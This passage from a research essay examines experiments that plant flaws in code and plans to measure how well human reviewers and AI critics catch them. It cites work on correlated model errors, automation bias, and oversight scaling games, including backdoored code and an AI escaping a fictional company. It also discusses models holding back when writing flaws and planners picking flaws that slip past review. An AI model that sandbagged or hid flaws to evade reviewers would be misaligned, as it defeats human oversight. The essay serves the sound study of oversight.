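Wei and colleagues validated each bug in several steps. They ran the tests on the original code to confirm that enough passed. They then introduced the bug and confirmed that enough of those tests failed. Next, they weakened the tests and confirmed that some of the failures disappeared. Finally, they restored each changed file on its own and required at least one failing test to pass again. This last step shows that every changed file contributes to the bug, which helps with scoring because a reviewer who points to any of those files has found part of it. The tests must also give the same result every time,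 or a failure caused by an unreliable test could be mistaken for a flaw.

A failed test proves that the program behaves differently, but the difference may be trivial, such as the wording of a log message. Foster and colleagues counted a mutant as a real change if it altered the program's internal state, even if the effect never reached the output. That was reasonable for their purpose of testing small units of code, but a reviewer who ignores a change that no user or other program could notice has arguably done nothing wrong. The experimenter should therefore write down which requirement each flaw breaks, so that whoever confirms the flaw can check this too.

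The experimenter has to hide the proof from the reviewers, along with any traces of how the flaw was written. Meta prompted the model to mark each bug with a pair of comments, which an experimenter would have to remove. Wei and colleagues deleted the project's version history before the solver began, so that the solver couldn't look up the original code. Reviewers normally have that history, so an experimenter may prefer to rebuild it with the flaw included.

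Plans and essays have no tests to run, so people have to read each one and agree that its flaw is real and serious. A model can write a hundred flawed plans quickly, but checking them takes roughly as much work as checking a set written by people, so using a model saves little work overall.

### When the writer and the critic are alike

The critic that helps the reviewers may do unusually badly or unusually well on the flaws if the same company built both the critic and the model that writes the flaws, or if the two were trained on similar data.

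A model may do badly at reviewing a similar model's work because similar models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed more often on wrong answers if they came from the same company or if both were accurate, even when different companies had built the accurate ones.

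A model judging another model's work tends to accept mistakes it would make itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark other models' written answers to questions without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. One version of Qwen2.5 rated a smaller Qwen2.5 model above a Llama model that was ten points more accurate. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, so using critics from a different company may help less as models improve. They caution that these findings are correlations and that they had to use multiple-choice questions to measure similarity.

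A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Goel and colleagues build on an earlier measure called error consistency:

κ = (c<sub>obs</sub> − c<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − c<sub>exp</sub>)

Here c<sub>obs</sub> is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c<sub>exp</sub> is the share expected if their mistakes were independent. A κ of 0 means that the mistakes overlap no more than by chance, and 1 means that they fall on the same questions. If both models are wrong on a share *e* of the questions, it follows that the critic is wrong on

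e + κ(1 − e)

of the questions that the writer gets wrong. With e = 0.2 and κ = 0, the critic would fail on 20% of the writer's mistakes. With κ = 0.5, it would fail on 60%. Reviewing a piece of work is different from answering the same question, and a critic can do better if it runs the code, so this is only an illustration.

The calculation applies best to accidental flaws, which the writer failed to recognise as mistakes. A writer that plants a flaw deliberately can identify what is wrong, and a similar critic probably can too. The critic may even have an advantage, since it may predict the kinds of bug the writer tends to plant or recognise the writer's coding style. The measured detection rate would then overestimate how often reviewers catch flaws from other sources. None of these studies tested this directly.

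Sonwane and colleagues' repair results allow a small check for blind spots shared between a bug's writer and its repairer, since Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the bugs and was also one of the models that tried to repair them. If such blind spots mattered, Claude should have had more trouble than GPT-5 with the accidental bugs Claude wrote. Claude's success rate was 22 points lower on these bugs than on the reversed human changes in R2E-Gym, and GPT-5's was 15 points lower. Compared with SWE-smith, both were about 24 points lower. Only the first comparison suggests a shared blind spot. Both comparisons concern repair, where the model already has a description of the problem, and a blind spot should matter more when a critic first has to notice that something is wrong.

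A better test would pair writers and critics from different companies in every combination. Suppose critic A catches 50% of the flaws by writer A and 70% of those by writer B, while critic B catches 75% and 55%. The average catch rate is 52.5% when writer and critic come from the same company and 72.5% when they don't. The 20-point gap can't come from one critic being better or one set of flaws being harder, because each critic and each set counts equally in both averages. The experimenter should test deliberate and accidental flaws separately, since critics may catch fewer of one kind when the writer is from their own company, but more of the other.

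Shared blind spots are sometimes part of what an experiment should measure. Where one model both writes and reviews the code, as at OpenAI, an experiment should use flaws from that model so that the result includes the effect of those blind spots. The result becomes misleading when somebody applies it to an institution that uses a different critic.

### Writers that refuse or hold back

Some models will refuse to write certain flaws, especially ones that look like security holes, which leaves a milder set than the experimenter intended. Suppose the experimenter requests 100 logic errors and 100 security flaws, and the model refuses 60 of the security requests. If reviewers catch 80% of the logic errors and 40% of the security flaws, they will catch 69% of the flaws in the resulting set, compared with 60% in the intended one.

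The experimenter should therefore record every request, including the refused ones, and report detection rates for each kind of flaw. Weighting the two rates equally gives the correct 60% in this example, but only if the security flaws the model wrote are about as hard to detect as those it refused to write. A model that refuses less often can fill the gaps, but then the two kinds of flaw come from different writers, which may itself cause a difference in detection rates. Honest tasks mostly avoid the problem because they don't ask the model for a flaw.

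A model that agrees to write flaws but doesn't do its best is harder to notice than one that refuses. It might write easy flaws because its training discouraged harmful code, or because it has some reason to make the reviewers look good. Each flaw could still pass every validation check, since those checks test whether a flaw is real, not how hard the model tried. The reviewers would catch most of the flaws, and the experimenter might conclude that this model's flaws pose little danger.

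A model may be holding back if a weaker model from the same company writes flaws that reviewers find harder to catch. It may also be holding back if its accidental mistakes are much harder to catch than its deliberate ones in work of similar size, or if it easily finds flaws far subtler than any it will write. Each pattern can have innocent explanations, such as a poor prompt. Training the model with a reward for writing harder flaws might bring out more of its ability, but Wei and colleagues' results suggest that models learn little from such a reward.

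As with human authors, a low detection rate on validated flaws still shows a real weakness, whether or not the writer was trying.

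## How reviewers behave on flaws their tools miss

An experimenter who wants to know what people add to their tools could plant only residual flaws, because no others help to measure *h*, the share of residual flaws that reviewers catch. This works only if reviewers search for those flaws as hard as they would in ordinary work. A reviewer who trusts a tool has a reason to search less where it flags nothing, and that trust depends on what the tool has done before, including earlier in the same session. So *h* can change if the tool's record changes, even with the same reviewers and the same flaws.

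It can be sensible for reviewers to search less in code that an AI critic hasn't commented on. Suppose one function in ten contains a flaw, and the critic comments on 20% of the sound functions. If the critic catches 90% of the flaws, a function without comments has a 1.4% chance of containing one, and a reviewer with limited time should look elsewhere. If it catches a third of the flaws, the chance is 8.5%, close to the original 10%. A reviewer who is used to a critic that catches 90% of flaws will search these functions too little when given one that catches a third.

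Reviewers also see only part of a tool's record. They notice a false alarm when they check it, but they can't tell a miss from sound work unless they find the flaw themselves. In *Closing the Gap* (2024), a study of an AI vulnerability detector, 30% of users said they had lost trust in the tool after frequent false alarms. Conversely, a trade like the one Trębacz and colleagues made, which accepted slightly more misses for fewer false alarms, could presumably lead people to trust a tool more even though it catches fewer flaws.

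### Developers who start from an AI-written review

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues tested this on code. They planted 48 issues in 12 short Java and Python programs, and 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, wrote 72 reviews. For a third of the reviews, the developers worked alone. For another third, they started from a review by GPT-4 and could keep, change or delete its comments. For the rest, they started from a review that named every planted issue, which the researchers had written but presented as automatic.

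GPT-4's reviews named 42% of the planted issues on average. Developers who started from them caught a median of 50%, the same as developers who worked alone. If they had kept all of GPT-4's correct comments and caught half of what it missed, they would have reached 71%. If they did keep all the correct comments, the 50% result implies that h, the share of GPT-4's misses that they caught, was only about 14%. If they kept 89% of them, which is the average share of GPT-4's issues that they kept, h would be about 22%. These estimates are rough because they combine a mean with a median.

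Tufano and colleagues blame anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting point. Another explanation may be that GPT-4 found the easy issues and the developers would have missed the others anyway. To separate these explanations, we would need to know how often developers who worked alone caught the issues that GPT-4 missed. The lines that reviewers commented on give some support to anchoring. Reviews written without help covered 484 different lines in total, while those that started from GPT-4's comments covered 371. Individual reviews covered about as many lines either way, so GPT-4's comments seem to have led different reviewers to the same places. This would also make extra reviewers less useful. Two reviewers who each catch 30% of the residual flaws independently will catch 51% between them, but two who look in the same places may catch little more than 30%.

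The developers still did some searching themselves. Those who received the complete list kept about four issues from it and added between five and six of their own. They also took no less time than people working alone. But nobody used the same kind of review on more than one program, so the developers had little chance to learn how good each kind was.

The study was also small, with roughly 56 judgements of residual flaws, many from the same reviews. An experiment needs about 90 independent judgements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in h from 0.5 to 0.3. Most of the issues concerned maintainability, such as duplicated code, rather than wrong behaviour. An automatic draft may also help reviewers find some flaws. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Spadini and others in which existing review comments helped 85 participants find particular types of bugs that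 they might otherwise have overlooked.

Experiments with newer assistants suggest that people's reviewing habits change quickly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined how people oversaw a coding agent whose work contained defects. Some participants reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own code, which might not reveal the defect. Others saw evidence of a defect but still didn't get it fixed. Participants did better in the second round, so an h measured in someone's first session with an agent may not hold for later sessions.

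In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), engineers looked longer at code when a label said a language model had written it, but they didn't review it more thoroughly. Experimenters therefore can't use the time reviewers spend looking at code as a substitute for counting the flaws they catch.

### Cancers that the software missed

Studies of breast screening measure reliance more directly, because they compare readings of the same mammograms with and without the software. Biopsies or later screening establish which patients had cancer, so the researchers know what the readers should have found.

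*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) followed up a British trial of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. In that trial, the software made no significant difference to how well 50 readers detected cancer. But it missed too few cancers to show what readers do when it fails, so the researchers assembled 60 new cases in which it missed 20 of 30 cancers. It put no marks on nine of the 20 and marked only the wrong areas on the other 11.

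Twenty readers from the trial saw the new cases with the software's marks. They recalled only 52% of the cancers, meaning they called those patients back for further tests. This was so low that the researchers showed the same cases to 19 other readers without the marks, who recalled 68%. The gap was widest for cancers the software hadn't marked at all. Readers recalled 21% of these with the software and 46% without it. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the films, but leaving them out only changes these figures to 33% and 54%.

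The two groups may have differed in skill, since the researchers did not assign readers at random. Readers with the software also did worse on the ten cancers it marked correctly, recalling 81% of them compared with 90% for readers without it. If that nine-point gap reflects a difference in skill, reliance on the software could account for about 12 points of the 21-point gap on the visible cancers it left unmarked, or fewer if its correct marks helped readers.

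*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by testing the same people twice. Ten experienced readers from the British screening programme read 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system that missed 14 of the 40 cancers. On those 14, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. All ten used the AI in the second session, so the order may have affected the result. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the readers also had little experience with such systems.

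| Cancers that the software missed | Caught without software | Caught with software |
|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues, no mark at all | 46% | 21% |
| The same, without probably invisible cancers | 54% | 33% |
| Alberdi and colleagues, marks only in wrong areas | 66% | 53% |
| The same, without probably invisible cancers | 67% | 55% |
| Taib and colleagues, all missed cancers (medians) | 71% | 39% |

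An eye tracker recorded how the readers in the 2026 study searched. On cancers the AI missed, their gaze settled on a point 0.44 times a second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. This fall of about 6% is far smaller than the fall in detection, so the readers may also have judged what they saw differently. Alberdi and colleagues had suggested that readers may either stop searching too soon or notice a doubtful sign and take the lack of a mark as reassurance that it is harmless. For code, a record of which files a reviewer opened would help detect a search that ended early, but it wouldn't show whether the reviewer had seen a flaw and dismissed it.

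Readers don't always follow the AI. When it wrongly flagged healthy patients in the 2026 study, readers correctly cleared 39% of them, compared with 21% when they had worked alone.

The 2004 readers were told to examine the films as usual before looking at the software's marks, but this evidently didn't prevent the problem. The researchers had also tried to hide how much worse the software would do on the new cases, and some readers didn't notice. Of the ten who answered a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial, and five found its marks more useful than before. So people may not learn during a session that their tool is failing, especially if nobody tells them which flaws they missed.

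### Wrong ratings, and when searching less helps

A tool can also mislead people by giving a wrong verdict. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten of these supplied ratings were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the AI system was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The radiologists did not rate any cases without AI, a limitation Diagnostic Imaging also noted, so the 12 cases the system got wrong may simply have been harder. If they were not, the result suggests that experience only partly protects people from being misled by a wrong AI rating.

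Relying on a good tool can still improve the overall result. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 12 radiologists read 150 examinations with and without AI. With AI, they looked directly at less of the breast (9.5% of its area, down from 11.1%) but spent longer on the areas with cancer. Their accuracy rose from 0.93 to 0.97 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and their reading time hardly changed. A narrower search is therefore acceptable in itself, but it becomes harmful when the tool misses something.

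What people are told about a tool also affects how much they rely on it. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, told participants about the software's drawbacks before they searched for cancers. A mild warning had no effect, but a stronger warning with fuller instructions reduced over-reliance. If an experimenter warns reviewers more strongly than their institution would, h will probably be too high.

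### What carries over to code and plans

The direction of these effects probably carries over to code, but their size may not. In the study by Gommers and colleagues, radiologists spent about 30 seconds on each examination, while the developers in the 2024 experiment typically spent 40 minutes or more on a program. The developers could also run the program and its tests, which gave them evidence that didn't depend on GPT-4, whereas a radiologist has no such check while reading.

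Another difference is that a screening tool and its reader look for the same thing, while a programmer's tool may cover only some kinds of flaw. Reviewers who know that a fuzzer finds crashes still have reason to check whether the program does what its users want. An AI critic may comment on anything from spelling to design, so reviewers can easily take the absence of a comment as approval. Reliance is therefore probably a bigger problem with AI critics than with fuzzers.

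A critic's overall judgement of a plan is more like the ratings that Dratsch and colleagues supplied than like marks on a mammogram. Reviewers usually can't test a plan before somebody carries it out, so they have less evidence for overruling a critic that rates a flawed plan as sound. This is a reason to expect reviewers to rely on critics more for plans than for code, but none of these experiments used plans.

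Reviewers under pressure to increase their output may also rely on a critic more than volunteers with time to spare do. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites a mid-sized company where management told staff to double their output with AI. The volume of code to review grew to match, and AI review largely replaced human review. Flaws are also rarer in most real work than in experiments. In the 2004 study, the patient had cancer in half of the cases, and the researchers warned that this proportion could affect how people judge the cases.

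### "AI assistant" covers very unequal tools

A result about reliance on one assistant may not hold for another, because assistants differ so much in what they catch. Gnieciak and Szandala (2025), in *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools*, ran three static analyzers and three language models on ten small C# projects with 63 vulnerabilities. They scored each tool by combining its recall R, the share of vulnerabilities it found, with its precision P, the share of its reports that were correct:

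F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The analyzers SonarQube, CodeQL and Snyk Code had F1 scores of 0.26, 0.39 and 0.55. The language models GPT-4.1, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3 scored between 0.75 and 0.80. An experimenter needs the recall, because it corresponds to *a* in the earlier formula. Since precision can't exceed 1, recall must be at least F1/(2 − F1), so each language model found at least 60% of the vulnerabilities on average. But the models often gave the wrong line or column, which could matter if a reviewer looks only where a model's comment points.

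*GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) reported nearly the opposite result. It tested the review feature of Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant. The feature, still a preview release in February 2025, made fewer than 20 comments across seven collections of code with hundreds of known vulnerabilities. Most of the comments were about spelling and style, and none identified a known vulnerability. On one project, it reviewed 1,011 files and made a single comment, about a typo. On another, it made no comments at first and seven when asked again. Some of these submissions were far larger than an ordinary code change, which may have made the feature look worse than it would in normal use.

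The age of the models can't fully explain the difference. Copilot's review feature couldn't process one configuration file, but its chat feature found vulnerabilities in the same file when the researchers asked it to. An experiment that reports only that reviewers had "Copilot" would leave out the most important detail, which is the feature they used.

Human reviewers and language models may also notice different issues. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared people's review comments with those of ChatGPT-4 Turbo, by then an old model. The model flagged only 10% of the issues that people had raised, and about 40% of the additional issues it flagged were meaningful. If a tool and its reviewers catch such different flaws, the reviewers can add a great deal by searching for themselves, but much of that contribution will be lost if they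 only check the tool's comments.

All these tools are older than the ones reviewers would have in late 2026, so the scores are mainly useful as a warning that tools vary widely. The experimenter should run the exact version and settings that the reviewers will use, shortly before the experiment. Reviewers may keep trusting a tool after it changes. Hall quotes an editorial on the study by Taib and colleagues, in which the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers might overlook changes in performance after a software update. She recommends that each institution test its system regularly on local cases.

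### Giving the tool a realistic record

If a set contains only residual flaws, the tool never helps reviewers find a planted flaw. Reviewers who notice this will ignore the tool and search everything themselves, so they may catch more residual flaws than they would at work. If the tool instead catches nearly every flaw, such as 57 of 60 (95%), reviewers have little reason to keep looking, and they may catch fewer residual flaws than they would with a tool that catches 60%.

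Suppose a tool catches 60 of every 100 flaws in ordinary use. An experimenter plants only residual flaws, and the reviewers come to distrust the tool and catch half of the planted flaws, so h = 0.5. The experimenter uses the earlier formula to predict a detection rate, D, of 80% in ordinary use. But the tool is often right in ordinary use, so the reviewers search less and h falls to 0.3. D is then 72%, and 28 of every 100 flaws get through instead of the predicted 20. The difference is larger with a weaker tool. If the tool catches only 10 of every 100 flaws, the same fall in h reduces D from 55% to 37%.

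Reliance can also cancel out the benefit of a better tool. If an institution replaces a tool that catches 60% of flaws with one that catches 70%, and h falls from 0.5 to 0.3 as reviewers come to trust the new tool, D falls from 80% to 79%. An institution that looked only at the results of the tool-only run would expect an improvement.

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, concludes that people should stop reviewing most code written by AI agents. He argues that reviewers approve such code because it looks correct and passes its tests, and that they will find fewer additional flaws as agents improve. The formula illustrates this decline. Out of 100 flaws, people catch 20 that the tools miss when a = 0.6 and h = 0.5, but only three when a = 0.9 and h = 0.3. However, his paper contains no new measurements of h, and those three flaws may be serious. He would keep human approval for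 high-risk changes, where an accurate estimate of h would be most valuable.

Experimenters can therefore analyse residual flaws on their own, but reviewers should usually encounter them in a session where the tool also catches other flaws about as often as it does in use. The exception, as with the realistic mix, is work that developers have already run through the tools. The only flaws in a realistic session would then be residual ones, among plenty of sound code, and the experimenter should tell reviewers that the tools have already run.

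In any practice round, the tool should be right as often as it usually is as well. Ten correct answers in a row, as in the 2023 experiment, are useful for studying how people respond to a tool they trust, but they would make reviewers too confident in one that is often wrong. If reviewers wouldn't normally learn which flaws they missed, they shouldn't learn this between tasks either.

To measure the effect of reliance, the experimenter can randomly choose some reviewers to work without the tool and compare how many of the same residual flaws each group catches. The group without the tool also has to find the flaws the tool would have caught, which may leave less time for the residual ones. A third group could write its reviews before seeing the tool's output, as Tufano and colleagues recommend. The experimenter should save those reviews before showing the output, because the readers in the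 2004 study were told to look at the films first and may not have done so.

The order of the material also matters. In an experiment by Fregnan and others, which Tufano and colleagues describe, 106 reviewers were more likely to catch bugs in the files they saw first. Shuffling the files and tasks for each reviewer keeps the residual flaws from falling mostly at the end and lets the experimenter see whether h changes during the session. If reviewers with the tool catch 50% of the residual flaws in the first hour and 30% in the third, while those without it go from 50% to 45%, about five points of the 20-point fall are probably due to tiredness and most of the rest to growing reliance on the tool.

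## What such experiments can say about a superhuman planner

Even an experiment that accounts for the tools and the reviewers' habits uses only flaws that people or current models can write. Its result can still be evidence about a more capable planner, but a low detection rate is much stronger evidence than a high one.

### Why failure carries over better than success

If a planner wants its flaws to get past reviewers and could write the same flaws as an informed author, the detection rate on the author's flaws is an upper bound on the rate for the planner's. If reviewers catch 30% of the author's flaws, they should catch at most 30% of the planner's, apart from sampling error. If they catch 95% of the author's flaws, they could catch anywhere from 0% to 95% of the planner's.

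A high catch rate on the author's flaws is weak evidence about a superhuman planner, partly because the planner can choose which flaws to submit. Suppose each draft flaw has an independent 5% chance of getting past the reviewers. If an author submits every draft, the reviewers will catch about 95% of them. But with 50 drafts, there is a 92% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>) that at least one would get through. A planner that could tell which one would submit only that draft.

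Reviewers' failure to catch planted flaws carries over to a superhuman planner only if the planner has the same opportunities as the authors who planted them. Authors who could run the reviewers' critic hundreds of times may do better than a planner that has never seen it. The reviewers must also stay the same. If an institution learns that its reviewers overlook a certain kind of flaw and trains them to look for it, the old result no longer applies. Finally, the planner must be better than the authors at hiding flaws, not just at planning, since a system could plan supply chains better than any person and still know little about how reviewers read.

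Success at catching planted flaws carries over to a superhuman planner when the check works equally well whatever the author's ability. For example, a strict type checker rejects every program that contains a type error, so even a superhuman planner could not get one past it. But the planner could introduce a different kind of flaw, so the experimenter would also have to show that the checks cover every serious flaw the work could contain. That may be possible for a short function with a complete formal specification, but it is hardly possible for a business plan.

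### When the planner's errors are accidental

A planner that makes honest mistakes doesn't choose them to get past the reviewers, so the author's rate is no longer an upper bound. The planner may never make the mistakes that reviewers missed in the experiment, in which case those misses are little evidence of how reviewers would do against it. Their successes would carry over if the planner's mistakes resembled those in the set, but there is evidence that mistakes become harder to spot as the writer improves.

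Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models answer questions and then judge one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions by a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by a much stronger one, Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong answer. The stronger model came from the same company as the judge, so shared blind spots may explain part of the difference, but nearly all the judges showed the same pattern.

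The researchers' explanation is that weak models often contradict themselves, which makes the mistake easier to spot. Strong models may overlook a case early and then reason consistently from there, so the solution looks sound. The judges had no tools, and a reviewer who could run a calculation might have caught more mistakes.

Reviewers can catch a smaller share of a stronger model's errors and still miss fewer in total, because the stronger model makes fewer errors. Suppose the weaker model is wrong on 40 of 100 tasks and the stronger one on 10. At the rates above, reviewers would catch 27 of the weaker model's errors and miss 13, but catch only two of the stronger model's and miss eight. The stronger model would have to be wrong on more than about 15 tasks before reviewers missed more of its errors than of the weaker model's. An experiment on accidental flaws should therefore report how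 often the writer makes mistakes as well as how many the reviewers catch. The harm each mistake could do matters too, since people may give a more capable planner more important work.

### Raising the opponent's ability

Experimenters can try to predict how often reviewers would catch flaws from writers more capable than today's by keeping the reviewers and tools fixed, using increasingly capable models to write the flaws, and extrapolating the detection rate. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) developed a related method in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, with AI models as both overseers and opponents.

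They had models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from getting away with something. Each model received one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, on the Elo scale used in chess. If these ratings are E<sub>G</sub> for the overseer and E<sub>H</sub> for the opponent, the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(E<sub>H</sub> − E<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>)

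Equal ratings give 50%. If the opponent is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins one game in 11, or about 9%.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They expected three stages. Models below some level of general ability can't really play a game, so small improvements in ability don't raise their game rating. Above that level, the rating rises in a straight line as general ability increases. Once models play as well as the game allows, the rating stops rising. A simple counting game showed all three stages. For the oversight games, the researchers used a statistical criterion to decide which stages the data supported.

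In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. In Backdoor Code, the opponent hides a flaw in a program and the overseer looks for it. In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it and a third model narrates. The last column of the table gives the calculated chance that oversight succeeds when the opponent is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

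| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Opponent's rating as general ability rises | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Stays flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Stays mostly flat | 9.4% |

These success rates are for a chain of overseers. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and every step has to succeed. Suppose a model's game ratings as overseer and as opponent both rise one point for each point of general ability, and the first overseer's game rating equals that of the final opponent, which is 400 points more capable in general. Direct oversight then succeeds 50% of the time. With one model halfway between them, each overseer is 200 points ahead in the game and wins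 76% of the time, so both steps succeed 58% of the time. With three steps the chance falls to 56%, so two steps are best.

Engels and colleagues used the best number of steps for each game. An institution whose reviewers oversee the planner directly uses only one step, so by the same calculation it would do no better than the rates in the table.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) correctly reports that debate had the highest success rate of the four, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, and debate's rate at this gap is less than two percentage points higher. In Wargames, the opponent's rating hardly depends on its ability, so the 9.4% presumably reflects a game that favours the opponent from the start more than the 400-point gap.

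### What the game on flawed code measured

Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to a planted-flaw experiment. The opponent received a Python program that solved a competition problem. The opponent then proposed five possible backdoors, built the most promising one and supplied an input to trigger it. The altered program had to pass the original tests and give a wrong answer on the trigger. The opponent had up to five attempts, and lost if none worked. If one did, the overseer read the program five times with the comments removed, and the majority verdict decided whether it had caught the backdoor.

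More capable opponents won more often because they were more likely to produce a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the overseer than those of less capable models. An experimenter who plants only validated flaws, as an oversight experiment should, would therefore have seen no fall in detection over this range of models. The 10.0% can't be used to forecast the detection rate on validated flaws.

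Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found a sharp fall for accidental mistakes. One possible reason for the difference is that the programs were short and, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge, the backdoors were often obvious to people, so more capable models had little room to do better. Flaws spread over several files might show a different trend.

### Why the trend may break

The models in these experiments had Chatbot Arena scores from 1103 to 1377, so the widest gap between any two was 274 points. The success rates for a 400-point gap come from extending straight lines past the data. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest opponents won only about half of their games against the weakest overseers, so the observed success rate for oversight never fell close to 10%.

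The calculation assumes that neither side's rating levels off. The forecast is too pessimistic if opponents reach the point where a flaw can't be hidden any better, and too optimistic if overseers stop improving first. A new ability could also change the slope, for example if a planner learned to predict what a particular reviewer would read closely. The scale is another weakness, because people's votes partly reflect which answers they like. The models were also playing a role that a prompt assigned them, so their behavior may be poor evidence of what a system with its own reasons to evade oversight would do.

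Random variation alone can make such a forecast nearly useless. Suppose three writers whose abilities are 100 points apart each write 100 flaws, and reviewers catch 80 of the weakest writer's flaws, 74 of the middle writer's and 67 of the strongest's. A straight line fitted to the log-odds of detection, as the Elo formula implies, predicts that reviewers would catch about 35% of the flaws by a writer 400 points above the strongest. But even if the true relationship is a straight line, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 72%. More flaws would narrow this interval, and a wider range of writers would help more, but neither can show that the line stays straight outside the tested range.

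Experimenters can at least check how well the method would have worked in the past by fitting the line to results for the weaker writers, predicting the detection rate for the strongest writer's flaws, and comparing the prediction with the measured rate. Every flaw should pass the same validation, and the programs and types of flaw should be similar across writers. Otherwise, the line may reflect changes in the test set. A tool-only run for each writer would show whether the fall in detection comes from the tools or the human reviewers.

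Validation removes some of the subtlest flaws, and it may remove more of them as writers improve. The measured detection rate could then stay level while the true rate falls. This is a bigger problem for plans than for code, where a failing input can prove that a flaw exists.

### From code to plans

Reviewers can check some parts of a plan mechanically, such as whether the budget adds up or whether two steps need the same machine on the same day. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) argues that checking a claim isn't always easier than producing it, but lists false claims that are easy to detect because they break rules of syntax or arithmetic, or conflict with cited evidence, a formal specification or well-indexed facts. The important claims in a plan, however, are often predictions, such as that customers will accept a price or that an experiment will work. No program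 can test these before somebody carries out the plan, so an AI critic is usually the main tool.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) is an early test of how much a critic can help people find flaws in text. People wrote summaries of short texts and put a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw in each summary. Other people then reviewed the summaries, either alone or with eight criticisms written by a language model. Reviewers found the intended flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with the model's help. Each figure has a standard error of five points, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 4 to 32 points. The summaries' writers considered nearly the same share of the reviewers' criticisms valid in both groups (73% and 71%), so the extra catches didn't come from accepting many more false claims.

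The readers still missed more than half of the intended flaws with the critic's help. They also had an advantage that reviewers of a plan lack, because they could check the summary against the original text. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) provides better evidence on plans. In the study, 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned research ideas that experts had already reviewed, 24 from an AI system and 19 from other human researchers. Each spent about 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper. Another group of experts then reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

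| Average score out of 10 | Before execution | After execution |
|---|---|---|
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Before execution, the reviewers rated the AI ideas clearly higher than the human ideas. Afterwards, the human ideas scored higher, though with so few projects this reversal could be due to chance. Scores for the AI ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas, and this difference was statistically significant on all four measures that both sets of reviewers used. So experts who read the AI system's plans had missed weaknesses that execution revealed, although the system wasn't trying to hide anything. The plans came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, and a newer one might write plans with fewer such weaknesses.

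If two experts must confirm each planted flaw in a plan, the set will fill with flaws that experts can see on paper. Reviewers may do well on these and still miss flaws that appear only when the plan is carried out. Experimenters could use plans that somebody has already carried out, and ask reviewers to find the weakness that caused trouble later. They would also need several plans that worked, because any failed plan looks flawed in hindsight.

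Some plans may eventually get a partial checker. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) describes systems that Si and others built to automatically carry out ideas for training language models. This is possible because the experiments run on a computer and produce a score. A plan to reorganise a hospital can't be tried this way, and a plan whose failure would do irreversible harm shouldn't be tried just to see whether it is flawed.

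### How good AI critics are at expert work

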